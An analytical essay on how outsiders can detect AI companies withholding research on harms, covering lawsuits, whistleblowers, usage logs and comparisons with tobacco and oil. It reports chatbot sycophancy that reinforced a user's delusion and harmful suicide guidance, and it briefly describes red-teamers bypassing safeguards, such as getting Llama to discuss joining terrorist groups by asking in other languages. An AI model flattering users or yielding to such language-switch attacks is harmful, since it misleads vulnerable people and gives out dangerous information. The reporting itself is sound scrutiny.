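| A safeguard appears without explanation | Withheld finding | Caution, a new law or a rival's example | Whether it is too specific to be a guess |
| A researcher resigns | Declined study or withheld finding | Better pay, exhaustion or a quarrel about something else | Whether the researcher identifies a study |
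| A denial is oddly narrow | Withheld finding or downplaying | Lawyers word all the company's statements this way | Whether it words its good news as carefully |
| The company cites "no evidence of harm" but has done no study | Unstudied risk | The press officer assumed that somebody had checked | What the company did to look |

Some of these signs are visible only to people inside the company. When Meta halted Project Mercury, the public learned nothing from it at the time, because few outsiders knew the project existed. Resignations are easier to see but hard to interpret. The economists who left OpenAI might have been objecting to results it withheld or to studies it never let them do.

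An unexplained safeguard can be a good clue that a company has withheld a finding. For example, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) recount in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, that in 2020 OpenAI's staff looked closely at Replika, a companion app that used the company's technology. Some users said in forums that they needed their Replika companions to manage depression and suicidal feelings. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested how the company's model answered questions about suicide and eating disorders, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Staff argued about it in memos and on Slack. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for "adult content".

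An outsider who read the new rule in 2021 could have guessed that OpenAI was worried about people becoming attached to chatbots, and some of its staff were. But the guess would have been weak, because plenty of companies ban sexual material just to protect their reputation. Nothing in the rule pointed to Krueger's results on suicide, which were the more serious finding.

Narrow wording is a more common clue. OpenAI wrote in its explanation of the flattering GPT-4o update, quoted by Georgetown Law, that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged as part of our internal hands-on testing". Three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy, and the Times reports that this happened before the launch. Both accounts can be true if the team raised the problem on Slack but not in its formal test reports. Still, a reader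 of OpenAI's explanation would probably have concluded that nobody had named the problem before the launch, which is false if the employees are right.

Punishing every narrow statement would be a mistake, though. Dye and another economist, Beyer, later studied half-truths, in which a manager discloses one piece of information and withholds another. Stanford Graduate School of Business explains that a company that must tell the whole truth or nothing may choose to say nothing. Outsiders learned about the testers' doubts because OpenAI volunteered an incomplete account of them.

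A company's response to criticism can also reveal what data it holds. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Kwon, 1988) describes managers who stay quiet until investors hear bad news elsewhere, then release figures showing that things aren't as bad as people feared. Investors can then tell that the managers had been withholding information. When eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, it replied that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. OpenAI can therefore measure how long teenagers use its product, and could presumably also report how many use it for five hours a day. The reply doesn't prove that OpenAI had been withholding the average, since an analyst might have calculated it that week.

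A company can truthfully say that it has "no evidence of harm" without having looked for any. An outsider can learn more by asking what Bellwick has done to find out, whether anyone proposed a study that didn't happen, and whether the study it did was large enough to detect the harm. Bellwick can refuse to answer, but a flat refusal is slight evidence that it has looked, because a company that never looked could say so.

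### Usage logs

An AI company that keeps its users' conversations may only need to query them to learn about harm, while companies in most other industries have to set up a study first.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic and academic co-authors, examined 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, between 12 and 19 December 2025. The paper came out the following month. A small model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest for signs that Claude might be distorting someone's beliefs, values or actions. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's grasp of reality, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

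OpenAI was nearly as quick. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, its safety team analysed a sample of conversations after the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. By late October, the company had published estimates of how many users showed signs of psychosis, suicidal intent or emotional attachment.

Even one person outside the company can do a small version of this. Allan Brooks, a Canadian, became convinced during a very long exchange with ChatGPT that he had made a momentous discovery. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, studied the full transcript, according to Fortune (2025). He ran it through software that OpenAI had developed for its research with MIT and released to the public. More than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks showed "unwavering agreement", according to Futurism, which added that OpenAI either wasn't using the software or hadn't said that it was. Brooks's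 case was extreme, and the figure would mean more if we knew the rate in ordinary conversations, which OpenAI could work out but Adler couldn't.

We might call an answer *latent knowledge* if a company could get it from its own data but hasn't. It isn't a finding, but it raises *q*, because people are more likely to have done a study that takes a few weeks than one that takes years. For the same reason, if someone at the company has raised the question and nobody has looked, it is more often because the company chose not to.

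OpenAI seems to have had a lot of latent knowledge in early 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, report that its investigators were checking conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for self-harm or distress. In March 2025 Sam Altman and other leaders received a stream of odd emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had, and Altman asked colleagues to look into it. Meanwhile, according to the Raine family's lawyers, the company's moderation software was flagging hundreds of one teenager's messages for self-harm. So OpenAI may have had software that flagged signs of distress but nobody assigned to count the flags.

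This evidence suggests that OpenAI did not study how many users were in distress until some point in 2025. But Krueger told the Times that some harm to users was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". We should be a little careful with the claim that nobody was searching, because some of the employees spoke with OpenAI's approval. The claim is embarrassing for OpenAI but also convenient, because if the company never looked, it would have no findings to hand over.

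Privacy is a reason not to examine logs, since a list of users who seem psychotic would be dangerous if it leaked. But it is a much stronger argument against reporting a named person to the police than against counting cases. Sharma and colleagues did a count and viewed no user's data without permission. To do this, they studied each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow a person from week to week. This severely limits what the method can show about harms that build up slowly, such as loneliness.

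Rare problems are also hard to count. OpenAI compares the task to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose 700 of a million users show signs of psychosis, the 0.07% rate that OpenAI estimated. A classifier that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 630 real cases and about 10,000 false ones, so the raw count would be about 15 times too high. An executive would be right to hold back that count until someone had checked it, but an outsider who later saw the number in an email might take it for a withheld finding.

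Finally, researchers can rarely tell from logs what caused a change. In feedback that users submitted, Sharma and colleagues found that worrying conversations became more common over the year to late 2025, especially after May, when Anthropic released new models. They don't attribute the rise to the models, because different people may have started sending feedback, or users may have come to trust AI more. They also found no case of a user clearly adopting a value judgement that wasn't their own, but they warn that this isn't evidence that it never happens. People who regret following a chatbot's advice may never tell it so.

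AI companies have one good way to study causes, the A/B test, because they can choose at random who gets which version. Four employees told the Times that in OpenAI's test before the April 2025 launch, users were more likely to come back daily to the new version. The company could in principle also have compared signs of distress in the two groups. To reliably detect a rise of a fifth in a problem that affects 0.07% of users, a company needs about 600,000 users in each group, even with a perfect classifier. No university could recruit that many, but the two groups together would have been only about 0.15% of the 800 million people using ChatGPT each week by late 2025.

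The result would still need careful interpretation. People may confide more in a warmer chatbot, so the number of sad messages could rise even if nobody felt worse.

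## Which kinds of evidence have exposed withheld research?

A resignation or an oddly worded denial can raise suspicions, but outsiders have usually needed the company's own documents to confirm them. They have obtained or used these documents in six main ways.

| Route | Example | Time from finding to exposure | What it can prove | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Meta's Mercury pilot | 5 years (2020 to 2025) | Who knew what, and when | Legal advice, and anything irrelevant to the lawsuit |
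| Anonymous leak | Brown and Williamson's memo calling nicotine addictive | 31 years (1963 to 1994) | What a document said | Whatever the leaker didn't copy |
| Named whistleblower | Haugen's documents on Instagram | Up to 2 years (2019 to 2021) | What a document said, with a witness to explain it | Whatever the witness never saw |
| Regulator's demand | Unpublished safety studies of chemicals, which companies gave the EPA | Unknown, as the studies varied in age | How much unpublished research an industry has | Questions the regulator didn't ask |
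| Outside auditor or investigator | Valukas's report on GM's ignition switch | About 13 years (2001 to 2014) | How a warning travelled inside the company, or failed to | Whatever the company puts out of bounds |
| Re-reading published work | ExxonMobil's climate papers and advertisements | 13 years (2004 to 2017) | Downplaying | Anything the company never published |

Discovery is the most thorough way to expose withheld research, because lawyers can demand the documents related to a finding and then question the people who wrote them. They can also get raw data. In a copyright case, a judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million chat logs, rejecting its proposal to search for the relevant conversations instead, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. People suing over injuries could in principle use such data to do a study that the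 company never did.

Re-reading published material is the easiest method and needs nobody's cooperation. It will probably reveal more, since even Florida's lawyers overlooked OpenAI's part in the research trial on ChatGPT and loneliness.

### What came out in Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI produced many documents, but few about the risks of OpenAI's products. Musk claimed that the company had abandoned its charitable mission. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to SecurityWeek.

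Some exhibits do concern safety review. Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* describes an October 2015 email in which Sam Altman proposed a safety board as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. In an email a month later, which OpenAI has published, he suggested bylaws requiring the directors' consent to release any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. These emails show what the founders intended but contain no results from the tests OpenAI ran years later.

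The testimony about safety review is more recent. Mira Murati, the former technology chief, accused Altman of falsely telling her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip the company's internal safety board, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. She had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined the company as general counsel, according to TechYes' *Openai musk v altman mira murati* (2026).

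Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, had made what appears to be the same accusation in a 52-page memo to the independent directors. The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* shows that he got the story and the screenshots from Murati, so he was not an independent witness. He had not asked Kwon about it, and he didn't know whether the model, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through the safety board. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

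David Schizer, a nonprofit expert whom Musk's lawyers were paying $1,500 an hour, testified that directors could not tolerate a skipped review. But according to Piedmont Exedra, he was assuming that Musk's lawyers would prove the facts. Shivon Zilis, a former director, said the board had "voiced extreme concern" that OpenAI released ChatGPT without consulting it. She works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), so her account is less independent than Murati's.

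On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026), and it answered no questions about the allegations. Musk said he would appeal. The testimony about safety review bears on whether OpenAI followed its own procedures, but none of these witnesses described a test result that the company had hidden.

### Lawyers' messages

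*Attorney-client privilege* lets companies refuse to hand over confidential messages in which they ask for or receive a lawyer's advice. The copyright cases against OpenAI show its limits.

In 2018 an OpenAI employee downloaded pirated books from the website Library Genesis. The company used them to train two early models and deleted them in mid-2022. When authors sued, OpenAI's lawyers wrote that it had deleted the books "due to their non-use". They later withdrew that explanation and said every reason for the deletion was privileged.

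In October 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce most of the disputed Slack messages and emails after ruling that they were not legal advice, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025). In November, she also ordered the company to produce its lawyers' messages about the data deletion, partly because it had already disclosed one of its reasons for deleting the data.

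Judge Sidney Stein's *Opinion & Order* (2026) overturned the November order. He reasoned that "non-use" revealed nothing a lawyer had advised, so OpenAI had not given up its privilege by mentioning it. He had been less sympathetic at the hearing, saying it was "not a good look" that the company kept changing its position, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026).

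Both judges also declined to apply the crime-fraud exception, which had opened the tobacco lawyers' files. To invoke it, the authors had to show probable cause to believe that the messages themselves furthered a crime and that someone meant them to help commit or conceal it. Wang had read a sample in private before deciding that the exception did not apply.

If OpenAI withholds its lawyers' advice as privileged, it can't tell a jury that it honestly believed its conduct was legal. It has promised not to make that argument.

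These rulings are about pirated books, but the same distinction would matter for research on harm. If the psychologist at Bellwick, the invented chatbot company, discussed her loneliness results with colleagues on Slack, plaintiffs could probably get the messages. If she asked a company lawyer whether Bellwick had a duty to warn its users, that message would probably stay private. Sending the results to a lawyer would not make them secret. Stein criticised OpenAI's lawyers for telling a witness not to answer a question about facts that weren't privileged.

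A company's claim of privilege is weak evidence that the withheld messages are incriminating. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Risks Billions as Court Weighs Privilege in Copyright Row* (2025), the law professor Rebecca Roiphe asks why OpenAI was fighting so hard if its lawyers' messages confirmed the innocent explanation. But a company has good reasons to protect even harmless legal advice, since staff who expect opponents to read their questions may stop asking them.

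### Deleted messages and settlements

Discovery also fails if the messages no longer exist. Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI and Apple over competition. In February, OpenAI (2026) accused xAI of "systematic and intentional destruction" of evidence, alleging that it had told employees to use messaging tools that automatically delete messages.

OpenAI said that xAI and its sister company X had not produced a single email or text message. It asked the court to ban disappearing messages at both companies and appoint a neutral forensic inspector, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accuses Musk's xAI of systematic evidence destruction in antitrust case*. This is OpenAI's accusation, not a court finding. Some evidence may survive elsewhere. In a separate dispute in the same case, the judge refused to exclude Musk's emails at Tesla and SpaceX from discovery, according to MacTech's *Judge nixes Elon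 Musk's attempt to keep his emails out of discovery* (2026).

If a company destroys evidence because it expects a lawsuit, a judge can tell the jury to assume that the evidence was unfavourable. That penalty discourages deletion after a dispute begins, but it does much less to deter a company that has always deleted its messages automatically after a week, long before anyone considers suing.

People who raise concerns use disappearing messages too. Sutskever sent his memo about Altman as a disappearing email because he feared it would leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear". The memo survived and became an exhibit.

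Settlements can end the search for documents early. Garcia's settlement left her claim about Google's internal warnings untested. Authors suing Anthropic over pirated books had asked for its lawyers' messages before that case settled for $1.5 billion. Neither settlement shows that the company was hiding something. Anthropic said it was under "inordinate pressure" to avoid a trial that might have cost it as much as $1 trillion.

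### Protection for employees who speak up

An employee can expose a finding without waiting for a lawsuit, but may suffer financially for it. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million in shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after journalists reported on the agreements. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, but many of the risks that worried the signatories were not illegal.

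Dismissals are harder to judge. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. The timing is suspicious, but outsiders can't tell which account is true. Sayidali and her co-authors point out that almost nobody could prove the firing was retaliation, and that the executive's colleagues will have noticed this.

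California's SB 53, the law that requires developers to publish safety frameworks, also protects some of their staff from retaliation. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group it covers. The final law protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and it mainly covers reports of catastrophic danger or breaches of the law itself. Bellwick's psychologist studies loneliness, so neither her job nor her findings would probably qualify.

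The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would ban retaliation against people who report AI security vulnerabilities or "AI violations". Chuck Grassley, the Republican who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced it with support from both parties in May 2025, and 22 groups have endorsed it, according to the committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The bill went to a different committee, and the National Whistleblower Center was still campaigning for Congress to pass it in October 2026.

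In the European Union, the AI Act extends an existing directive on whistleblowers to people who report breaches of the Act. Under that directive, an employer who punishes someone after a report must prove that it had another reason. A similar rule would have mattered in the OpenAI dismissal, where the burden of proof is the main difficulty. But the rule covers only reports of lawbreaking, and a company can legally withhold an awkward study.

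No public case appears to have tested the new protections for AI staff, though some employees may have used them confidentially.

### A government study that stayed private

Governments can test AI models themselves but may not publish what they find. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking several AI systems at a security conference in Virginia, as part of a programme run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. They found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which summarises an investigation by WIRED. Meta's Llama model, for instance, would share information about joining terrorist groups when asked in Russian or Gujarati.

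The organisers finished a report, but NIST never released it. People familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that publishing such work had been "very difficult" even under President Biden. NIST declined to comment, so the claim about the motive depends on WIRED's sources. In the blog post *unofficial publication* (2025), a participant confirms that the report never came out and hints at the reason by mentioning the date, January 2025.

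NIST did publish a separate report from the same programme. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes a pilot evaluation of seven applications from five organisations. But the agency held back the study with the more alarming results. Company representatives had attended the conference, so some developers could learn about the weaknesses while their users could not.

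*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports criticism of the White House for keeping its framework for evaluating AI models secret. Without access to the framework, outsiders may not know which risks the government has looked for, let alone what it found.

### The cases nobody has exposed

The known cases of withheld research are only those that somebody exposed, so they can't show how common withholding is. Suppose one industry has withheld 20 findings and another has withheld 100. If half of the first industry's findings come out but only 5% of the second's, the public will hear about ten cases in the first and five in the second. The first industry will look twice as bad, even though it withheld far fewer findings.

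Older findings are also more likely to have come out. If each withheld finding has an 8% chance of becoming public in any year, about 28% will be public after four years and 92% after thirty. ChatGPT is only four years old, so we would expect to know of few withheld findings at AI developers even if they withheld as much as older industries did.

The exposed cases are also atypical. Plaintiffs' lawyers and journalists generally look for a clear result, a named executive and a large number of injured people, so a cautious memo about a small effect may never become public. A company that declined a study has even less to expose, perhaps only a rejected proposal. The record will therefore tend to contain too few declined studies relative to withheld findings, even if declining is more common.

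This bias can also make companies look worse than they are. People don't write exposés about studies that companies published promptly, so a list of scandals can't show what proportion of bad results companies disclose.

To estimate that proportion, someone would have to choose companies or topics without regard to suspicion and then read everything on file. The EPA's chemicals programme came closest, because it chose chemicals by the amount produced or imported, but its figures don't show how many of the unpublished studies had found harm.

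## How well does the comparison with tobacco and oil fit AI developers?

Few internal documents from AI developers have come out, so critics often argue from what older industries did. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Companies facing costly regulation have hidden or disputed evidence that their products did harm.
2. AI developers have similar incentives, and they control most of the data on how their products affect people.
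3. We should therefore expect AI developers to behave in much the same way.

### Three versions of the argument

In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) compared tobacco companies' funding of scientists with the funding that university computer scientists get from big technology companies, including OpenAI. At four leading universities, 77 of the 149 computer science professors whose funding they could establish (52%) had received money directly from these companies. Among professors who had published on the ethics of AI, 19 of 33 (58%) had. The share was also 58% among AI researchers in general, so the companies don't seem to have singled out the ethicists.

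Abdalla and Abdalla say they can't prove that technology companies mean to influence academics, because no lawsuit has produced documents like those that revealed the tobacco companies' intentions. They claim only that technology companies' money distorts research, whatever the companies intend.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes how companies delay regulation. In the disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, industries cast doubt on the risk and said there wasn't enough evidence to act yet. To show the resemblance to the AI debate, the paper presents three quotations for readers to identify. They come from a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, a 1990 paper against climate action, and a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed a California AI bill.

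The three industries do sound alike, but that is weak evidence of a shared motive, because anyone who sincerely thought the evidence was thin would say much the same. Casper and colleagues also criticise a 2024 article in favour of "evidence-based" AI policy because five of its seventeen authors had not disclosed their ties to industry. One of the five, Fei-Fei Li, later co-led the work behind *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report argues that governments should not wait for observed harm before they act, which suggests that people who call for more evidence are not always trying to delay action.

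Bak-Coleman and colleagues make the boldest comparison. After describing how several industries obstructed research, they write that "we should expect much the same" about the harms of social media, search engines and AI. They also put the most emphasis on who holds the data. Independent scientists could measure air temperature and count lung cancer cases, but they can't search ChatGPT's logs. In this respect, AI developers are better able to hide a harm than tobacco or oil companies were.

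A company that controls the data can also choose how strictly to test it. That choice can determine whether a result counts as significant, and few readers would notice it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that Meta's researchers used a lenient threshold for statistical significance (p < 0.1) in a study of Facebook's benefits for well-being. Meta and its academic partners were stricter when they studied the 2020 election. They found a 2.6% fall in votes for Trump among people who left the platform, with a p-value of 0.015. After they corrected for the number of things they had tested, the p-value rose to 0.076 and the result no longer counted as significant. The correction is good practice, and the studies were more than a decade apart, so this doesn't show a deliberate double standard.

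### Are the precedents as clear as they look?

Tobacco fits the first premise well, but Exxon fits it less neatly than these authors suggest. Exxon published much of its climate research, and its internal documents mixed acceptance with doubt. Yet Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that Exxon chose not to disclose its findings, and Bommasani and colleagues call the energy companies' internal evidence "conclusive". Our picture of the oil industry may also change. *INDRA* (2026), which describes a tool for searching industry archives, reports that scholars have only tens of thousands of pages of internal fossil fuel documents, but that lawsuits may release millions more.

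The premise is also only that some companies have hidden evidence, not that most would. Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept that companies often fix a problem, or announce and pay for a recall. Companies are more tempted to hide a problem when no remedy would save their profits, as with asbestos.

That suggests a narrower and probably better prediction, which is that AI developers will be fairly open about faults they can fix with a filter and least open about harms that come from features customers like, such as a chatbot's warmth and constant availability. OpenAI's early safety testing fits this prediction because it covered weapons before sycophancy, but OpenAI may have chosen that order simply because it thought weapons were more dangerous.

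### Warnings from the companies themselves

The most obvious difference is that AI developers talk about the dangers of their own technology, sometimes in extreme terms, whereas no tobacco executive said anything comparable about cigarettes. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10% (Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years (CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*).

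But a company can talk openly about distant dangers while saying little about present harms. Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023) quotes the journalist Natasha Lomas, who observed that AI executives happily joined in amplifying talk of existential risk but were much more reluctant to discuss the harms their tools were already causing.

Strauss and colleagues counted research papers, and their results give this some support. About 16% of the companies' generative AI papers dealt with safety or reliability, compared with 12% of the universities', but the companies concentrated on testing and adjusting models before release and published almost nothing on how chatbots influence users. However, the universities neglected that too, and Amodei's forecast about jobs does not describe a distant risk.

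Exxon is the better precedent here, since its advertisements cast doubt on its own published research. An AI developer could do something similar by publishing a frank system card for specialists and a reassuring advertisement for everyone else. The warnings show that AI developers don't deny every risk, unlike tobacco companies, which more or less did. But they don't show whether a company has been honest about a particular harm, such as loneliness.

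### Other differences

Many AI risks are forecasts, as climate change was when the oil companies first studied it. In both cases, there was no record of a past disaster for companies to hide. Bommasani and colleagues describe a 1980 booklet in which the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade body, promoted the growth of fossil fuels. Six months earlier, an engineer named John Laurmann had warned the institute's task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt".

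The reply works less well for extinction. Laurmann could point to physics and a measured rise in carbon dioxide. Hubinger's 10% is a personal judgement, so an employer that disagrees with it isn't contradicting a finding. Other AI risks are no longer just forecasts. According to foxphilip's *5 Takes on Mythos*, the International AI Safety Report treated AI cyberattacks as largely hypothetical in 2025 but described real incidents in 2026.

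AI also does a lot of good, and its harms are hard to trace. Abdalla and Abdalla concede both points, observing that it is much easier to point to a smoker's death than to show that an algorithm is damaging democracy. But oil has been very useful too, and we expect drug companies to disclose the side effects of good medicines. Even when a product's benefits justify selling it, they don't justify hiding its risks. The benefits do make motives harder to judge, because someone at an AI company may sincerely fear that an alarming headline will scare people away from something that helps them.

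Evidence about AI also goes out of date quickly. OpenAI, for example, markedly improved how its model handled difficult conversations about suicide between August and October 2025. If Bellwick, the invented chatbot company, spent six months studying loneliness, its result might be about a chatbot that nobody could use any more. That could be an honest reason not to publish, but a company with something to hide could also use it as an excuse, by keeping a bad result quiet until the next release and then calling it obsolete. An old result still shows what the company knew when it was selling the old model, which is what many of the lawsuits are about.

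Finally, publishing some of AI developers' findings would help attackers, a problem cigarette companies never had with their cancer research. Casper and colleagues propose that developers publish redacted documents and give the authorities the full versions. This seems a good answer as long as the authorities employ people who can understand the documents. Developers can also usually report how often a safeguard fails without explaining how to defeat it.

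### Do AI companies exaggerate the risks?

Some critics make almost the opposite charge, that AI executives draw attention to risks. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) argues that tobacco companies asked for more research on present harms, while AI executives point to future threats. Kayser-Bril writes that before 2023, politicians who discussed AI risks meant documented problems such as discrimination. In September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the AI executives' language about extinction and praised voluntary rules. She later pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act. That sequence doesn't show that the warnings changed her mind, and Kayser-Bril doubts that the executives agreed on a plan.

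Others suspect different motives. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, writes in The Batch that companies training large models have pushed governments to burden their competitors with regulation. An article in Undark argues that "doomsaying is great marketing." These theories are hard to test together. Companies use fear to avoid regulation in one and to obtain it in another, so almost anything a company did would fit one or the other.

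The best evidence that an AI company exaggerated risks would be the same kind that showed tobacco and oil companies downplayed them. It would compare the company's public warnings with what its staff had found and believed at the time. Private messages in which executives laughed at the dangers they described in public would be damning. The little private evidence we have, such as Sam Altman's 2015 emails about a safety board, suggests that executives took the dangers seriously, but it is weak evidence of what Altman believes now.

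The history of concern about extinction from AI also counts against the theory that the companies' warnings are purely a publicity stunt. David Krueger, who with two co-authors compared AI policy debates with tobacco, told Canada's parliament that this theory was "demonstrably false", because researchers had worried about extinction for decades before OpenAI or Anthropic existed (openparliament.ca). He allowed that executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product. The companies could still be exploiting the worry even though they didn't invent it.

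Outsiders can test some warnings directly. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview, citing its skill at hacking. Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did as well on a range of cyber tests and had been released without causing a catastrophe. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was unclear how much the ability to find flaws had improved, because spending on the search had risen at the same time. The UK government's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, reported a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. Anthropic may have overstated part of its warning, but the central claim was true.

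Lobbying is useful evidence too. A company that wanted regulation to keep out rivals would presumably ask for strict rules, but Altman threatened to pull OpenAI out of Europe if the rules there became too burdensome. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that in recent decades technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that keep out rivals.

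In *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) counted 249 signs in 100 news articles that the AI industry was bending regulation to its own interests. Complaints that "regulation stifles innovation" were among the most common. They chose articles about four summits and negotiations, where lobbying is bound to be in the news, so the count can't show how common the practice is. But it suggests that AI companies have mostly argued against regulation, as tobacco and oil companies did. A company can also oppose a strict law but welcome a mild one that its smaller rivals would struggle to follow.

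Hubinger's warning shows how little we can learn about motives from timing alone. It came weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, and Axios reports that many people saw it as either a terrible gaffe or calculated "fear marketing". But he also said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligent AI under human control, which would be a strange thing to tell investors if the warning were marketing.

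Even proof of a cynical motive wouldn't make the technology safe. *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, part of If Anyone Builds It's campaign against superintelligence, argues that executives' schemes have no bearing on how very capable machines would behave.

### A prediction or a reason to look?

Anyone who uses the comparison to predict a company's conduct still needs proof in each case. We can't learn from tobacco's history what Bellwick's psychologist found, who read her report or what the company said afterwards. That history can only change our estimate of how likely a company is to be hiding something. In the earlier example, a silent company had a 17% chance of hiding something if one study in five gave a result it would withhold. If we conclude from the history of tobacco and oil that the share is two in five, the chance rises to 29%, but anyone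 who accused every silent company would still be wrong about seven times in ten.

The comparison can justify scrutiny without that proof. A 29% chance of a hidden finding is ample reason to send in an auditor, just as bank inspectors check the accounts of banks they don't suspect of fraud. Bommasani and colleagues use the comparison this way. They say they aren't attributing the tobacco and oil companies' motives to AI developers, and they recommend that outsiders verify what developers say about safety.

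Casper and colleagues argue that thin evidence can be a reason to act. They distinguish rules about what developers may do with their systems from rules about process, such as duties to register models, assess risks and report incidents. Uncertainty may justify delaying a ban, but it strengthens the case for process rules, because these produce the missing evidence. The authors think making a company register a model unnecessarily would do negligible harm. Outside assessments would be a greater burden, and fear of exposure might discourage companies from investigating at all. To counter this, they would make risk documentation compulsory, since lawyers already advise companies not to put dangers in writing.

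Abdalla and Abdalla also chose tobacco to provoke a "negative gut reaction". Some colleagues who saw early drafts of their paper insisted that peer review protected computer science from its funders. The comparison made readers more willing to question this, because tobacco money had distorted medical research despite peer review. That is a fair way to get people to notice a conflict of interest. But disgust at cigarette companies is not evidence about a chatbot company, and readers who feel it may judge the company before anyone has seen the documents.
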